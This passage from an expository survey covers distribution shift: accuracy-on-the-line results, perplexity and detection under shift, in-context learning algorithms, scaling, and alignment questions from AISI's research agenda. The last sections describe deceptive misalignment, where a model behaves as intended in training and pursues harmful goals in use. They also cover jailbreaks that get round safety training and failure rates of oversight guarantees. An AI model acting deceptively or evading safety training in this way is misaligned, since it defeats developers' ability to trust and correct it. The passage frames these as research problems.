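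These benchmarks test the theory only loosely. Diversity shift resembles covariate shift, but test inputs from a region absent from training make the density ratio infinite, so bounds that require a finite ratio don't apply. Correlation shift usually changes the probability of a label given the misleading feature, which affects any rule that uses that feature. Few benchmarks measure such quantities. NICO++ includes measures of covariate and concept shift, and reports that earlier data sets covered only a narrow range of shifts. Good results on those data sets are therefore weak evidence about other shifts.

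### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary test data. Across many image data sets, the points lay close to a line, even for models with different architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training. Domain adaptation theory does not predict such a precise relation, because its bounds allow two models with the same ordinary accuracy to differ widely in accuracy after a shift.

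Researchers can use the pattern to predict a model's accuracy after a shift, but that accuracy may still be much lower than before. Two models whose accuracies fall from 90 and 95 per cent to 60 and 70 per cent, respectively, can still lie on the line. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that many examples of the pattern come from computer vision, and examines whether it holds for tables of data.

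In theory the relation can reverse, as in the harvest example, where using lorry traffic improves predictions in region A and worsens them in the new region. More recent experiments show that the answer also depends on what one measures:

- **Log loss.** *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows a model through training. On ordinary data, perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) fell as performance rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On shifted data, the most accurate saved version had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident and each mistake cost more. A bound on log loss may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy after a shift.
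- **Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image classifiers. Up to the 76 per cent accuracy of a standard network, more accurate classifiers were also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, so further gains in accuracy indicated almost nothing about detection. This matters for learners that abstain, whose guarantees come from testing the inputs and not from accuracy alone.

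Performance on one shifted test set may not predict performance on another. Scores on two shifted sets can rise together because both follow accuracy on unshifted data, so a general improvement in the model could look like a general resistance to shift. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each score that unshifted accuracy predicts before correlating the rest.

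### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as a step from learned functions to learned algorithms. Distribution shift can then affect the algorithm as well as the function.

Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trains on prompts that contain pairs (x, y) with y = βx, where β differs between prompts. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. At least two algorithms give the right slope for long prompts:

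- average the products xy;
- average the products xy, then divide by the average of x².

If the inputs in a new prompt have variance 4, the first algorithm gives a slope of 4β, while the second still gives the correct slope, β. A transformer that learned the first algorithm is therefore wrong by a factor of 4, even though the relation between x and y has not changed and the prompt contains enough information to find it. The second algorithm is more accurate for short prompts, so training favours it if the network can divide, but a network that can only add and multiply cannot divide exactly.

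The algorithm a real transformer learns therefore depends on its architecture and training. *Learning Theory*, from the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the question of whether theory can explain how efficiently in-context learners use examples and how they behave on unfamiliar inputs. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

### Are very large models nearly well-specified?

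A more optimistic argument starts from Ge and colleagues' result that maximum likelihood needs no correction for covariate shift when the model is correct. If very large networks can represent almost any function, they may be nearly well-specified, and covariate shift may increase their error only slightly.

Scaling results give this some support. Finzi and colleagues use a standard formula in which a language model's loss equals the unavoidable randomness of text plus two terms that shrink as the model and its data grow. If the formula holds at every scale, the loss approaches its best possible value as both grow. But this loss is an average over the training distribution. As in the example of the flat and spiky rules, a low average can hide large errors on rare inputs that become common after a shift.

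A class rich enough to contain the right rule also contains many wrong rules that fit the same data. Ge and colleagues' error formula, Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/n, becomes infinite if some parameter has no effect in training but does in the test, such as the weight on the pixel that was always red. A larger network can remove misspecification and still leave such parameters undetermined.

The experiments fit this account better than the optimistic one. Tests with random labels show that large networks can represent almost any rule on their training data, yet on Waterbirds and CelebA, ERM still falls far behind a method designed for the shift. On ColoredMNIST, however, ERM nearly catches up as the data increase, plausibly because a larger sample includes more digits whose colour contradicts the usual pattern. Very large training sets may likewise help by including inputs that would otherwise be unfamiliar.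 That would make shifts rarer, but it would not show that a model can cope with those that remain.

### What alignment researchers want to prove

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry about the same gap between training and use. AISI explains that a model may do well on its training loss but act unsafely in a different setting. In the worst case, the model would be "deceptively misaligned", behaving exactly as intended during training and pursuing harmful goals once in use. Like the classifier that swaps its answers when the pixel turns yellow, such a model fits the training data as well as a safe one does, so AISI wants to know which of the rules that fit the data a given architecture and training method will favour. It considers most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs to be after-the-fact stories, and wants theories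 that could have predicted the failures.

In its agenda, AISI also asks whether there is an upper limit on how quickly further training makes a model forget its safety constraints, and whether a PAC-Bayes or compression bound could limit the remaining probability of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. An ordinary bound would not be enough, because attackers choose their prompts. Even if only one prompt in a million succeeds under the training distribution, an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

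Average guarantees are also too weak where a single error could cause great harm. Some proposed methods for supervising AI systems come with proofs that a property such as honesty holds in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in a million, we would still expect a system that takes ten million actions to fail ten times. AISI asks whether developers can keep the error rate at ε after training, limit what a system can do in the remaining cases, or let it abstain from unsafe actions while still bounding its total regret.

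The most ambitious guarantee would be a regret bound that holds when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class and some actions are irreversible. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One ends its run, the other gives a reward of 1 in every later round, and nothing indicates which is which. Any strategy chooses the door that ends the run with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two possible arrangements, so its expected regret over T rounds in that arrangement is at least T/2. To guarantee lower regret, the agent needs some information about the doors before it chooses.
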